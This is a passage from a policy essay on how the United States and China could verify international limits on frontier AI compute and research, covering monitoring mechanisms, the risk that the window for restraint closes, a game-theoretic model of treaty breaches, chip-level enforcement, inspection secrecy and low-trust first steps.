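The draft treaty also restricts research, because better methods weaken any compute limit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking such restrictions.

| Target | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Secret projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known risks; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; leaders' public support for compliance; lie detection; sting operations |
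| Declared organisations (12) | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring software on staff computers; checks on chip-design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from several employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; education for researchers; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in capability; controlled workplaces |
| Declared chips (5) | Review of training for new methods; monitoring of what people ask models to do; review of training data; monitoring for prohibited experiments; allowing only approved models |
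| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge (3) | Preventing the development of models that can do AI research; preventing their spread; protecting algorithms and data |

Five of the 28 methods, including education and the whole last group, are more preventive measures than checks on compliance. Governments could introduce whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements quite easily. Methods that monitor what chips are doing need much more development.

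Some of the easy ways to check compliance are weak. A signed statement from five employees would not stop a competent government from running a secret project, and scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening staff. Search warrants have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members can demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice. The host has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded such an inspection.

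The main difficulty is that research needs very little hardware. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide, or around 10^21 operations in total. At the speed assumed above, eight chips would perform that many operations in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

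Inspectors might do better by looking for the results of secret research. A hidden team that discovered a much more efficient way to train models would probably want to use a large data centre to benefit fully, and the largest ones would be monitored. Inspectors there could review the training code and ask where an unfamiliar method came from. This wouldn't catch a team that also trained its model on hidden chips, so secret data centres remain the hardest problem.

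People are a better target for monitoring while human experts still do most of the research. Only thousands or tens of thousands of them can advance the frontier, and a government would struggle to recruit the best unnoticed. But companies are handing more of this research to their models, which anyone with the weights can copy. A secret project that needed only chips would have fewer people who might expose it.

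### Is the chance to act closing?

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide they want to. He lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder, from smuggled chips to public dependence on AI, and considers five almost impossible to reverse. These are better algorithms, entirely new approaches to AI, and the creation or release of catastrophically dangerous models, including ones that can operate without human help.

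Better algorithms and more widely scattered chips each make the other a bigger problem for verification. The draft treaty's research ban rests on an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, but Barnett cites estimates of up to 60. At that faster rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would need only 10^24 after just over one year, rather than after about four. A rival could then produce it within a year using 80 hidden chips instead of 8,000, while the number of unrecorded chips would probably grow.

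A dangerous model would also be very hard to get rid of. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and developers routinely make many copies during training. Even if a developer deleted every copy, other governments could not be sure it had, so Barnett thinks governments should prevent such models from being trained rather than rely on containing them later.

His argument is convincing about the direction of change but much less so about the timing, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ too widely to say whether governments have one year or several. He concedes that nobody knows where the "point of no return" is, and recommends acting early for that reason. But this reasoning would support acting early in almost any year. Barnett and Scher also both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt.

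Governments may also be able to check some things for longer than he suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments will still be able to track new chips, because so few factories can make them. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could prevent a particular capability forever, but think governments could still use verification to oversee the most advanced models while defenders prepare. Governments would then need to track the frontier for a few years at a time, which is much easier than controlling every small cluster for decades.

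### Detecting breaches or building the limits into chips

Governments could go beyond detecting breaches and build the limits into the chips. Chips could be designed not to take part in training runs above the limit, and to accept new rules only if all or most members had signed them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares agreements that rely on detecting breaches with agreements that build the limits into chips.

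Their model has two powers, and keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one breaks it, both start racing. Let *W* be the value of winning the race, *r* the risk that the race ends in catastrophe and *p* the chance that whoever broke the agreement first wins. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Breaking the agreement is then a mistake if

*W* × (1 − *r*) × *p* < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a government should break the agreement only if its chance of winning is above 74%. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%. Even for a government that was certain to win, a breach would be irrational if the risk of catastrophe were above 1 − 1/*W*, where *W* is the value of winning. That limit is 33% when winning is worth 1.5. It follows from Aarne and Petrie's own inequality, although they give it as 1/*W*.

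The model somewhat overstates how stable agreements would be, because it scores losing to a rival no higher than catastrophe. Most governments would strongly prefer losing to catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.5, the threshold in the first example drops from 74% to 61%.

The speed of detection matters because it affects *p*. When an agreement relies only on detecting breaches, a government that catches its rival cheating can start racing immediately, so the violator gains little by going first. If the chips themselves enforce the limits, the victim may have to find a way to unlock its own chips while the violator pulls ahead. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that relies on detection alone would probably be more stable. Hardware enforcement would be better if a few hours of cheating could be decisive, which they consider implausible at present.

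Their conclusion depends on finding breaches quickly. It applies well to declared data centres, where monitors might notice a prohibited run within hours or days, but less well to hidden ones, since even Parshall's inspectors have two years to find a site. A secret project with a year's head start would have a longer lead than American companies seem to have over their Chinese rivals now. Governments would need better ways to find hidden chips before they could rely on a fast response.

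Relying on detection has another weakness. All the members keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, which they could turn to prohibited training overnight if the agreement collapsed. Limits built into the chips would slow the collapse, but they are much harder to design. A chip can count operations but can't easily distinguish a calculation for a cancer study from one for a weapons programme. Whoever approved the rules could also use them to cripple a rival's industry. Between the United States and China, an agreement that relies on detecting breaches is the more realistic place to start.

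### Secrecy, espionage and cost

Inspectors could steal secrets from the companies they inspect. A list of who owns which chips is fairly harmless, but a record of how a company used them contains its most valuable secrets, including model weights and training methods. In 1999, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the government. Chinese officials would remember this if American inspectors asked to connect a device to a Chinese data centre.

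Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem. In the 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA experts began developing equipment that could examine material from a warhead without revealing the warhead's design, showing inspectors only a red or green light. Baker and colleagues propose a comparable system for AI, in which a sealed computer that both sides have examined would receive the secret data, run an agreed test and release only a small result, such as "pass" or "fail".

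Both sides would also have to trust the equipment. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a checking processor, and that the system would lock if the two gave different results. They think the extra security might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of a chip's cost. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of devices. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspecting one in every thousand would give a 63% chance of catching at least one of them.

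Military sites would be much harder to open to inspectors. A government may have good reasons to hide a defence data centre that has nothing to do with frontier AI, and its rival would understandably be suspicious. If an agreement set a high limit, the two sides could exempt military sites that were clearly too small to exceed it. Under a low limit, they could exempt few sites, because almost any military computer room would be large enough to exceed it.

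Verification could also harm people who follow the rules. Scher warns that governments could use the same tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Monitoring code at a few large companies is a limited intrusion, but searching for every group of 16 chips would mean inspecting thousands of ordinary businesses. These harms increase as the chip limit falls, which is another good reason to set it as high as is safe.

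### What governments could try with little trust

The two governments could begin by exchanging lists of their largest data centres. Barnett recommends sharing this kind of information, and doing so would reveal little because satellites can already detect most sites above 10 megawatts. Each government could compare the other's list with its own satellite images and ask about anything missing. The exchange wouldn't reveal small hidden sites, but it would test whether each government was honest about its large ones, which are the easiest to check.

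The United States and China could also develop the monitoring equipment together before agreeing on any limit. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, considers how both sides could trust such joint research. American and Chinese engineers could each try to break the other's devices, using old chips and an open-weight model so that neither side had to reveal secrets. They might then find out whether a tap or a sensor works before anyone's security depends on it. Some in the industry seem to support this kind of work. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major developers asked the American government to support work on tools for pacing AI.

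Either government can protect whistleblowers or improve its records of who owns AI chips without the other's permission. Better chip records would help the United States enforce its export licences even without a treaty. Incident notices would give each side some practice judging the other's honesty, at least when the damage is visible.

Visits would need more trust, so the first could be to just one declared data centre in each country. Inspectors would count the chips and install a camera without learning what the chips were used for. This count could support a limit of 10^27 operations per training run long before anyone could enforce a limit of 10^24.
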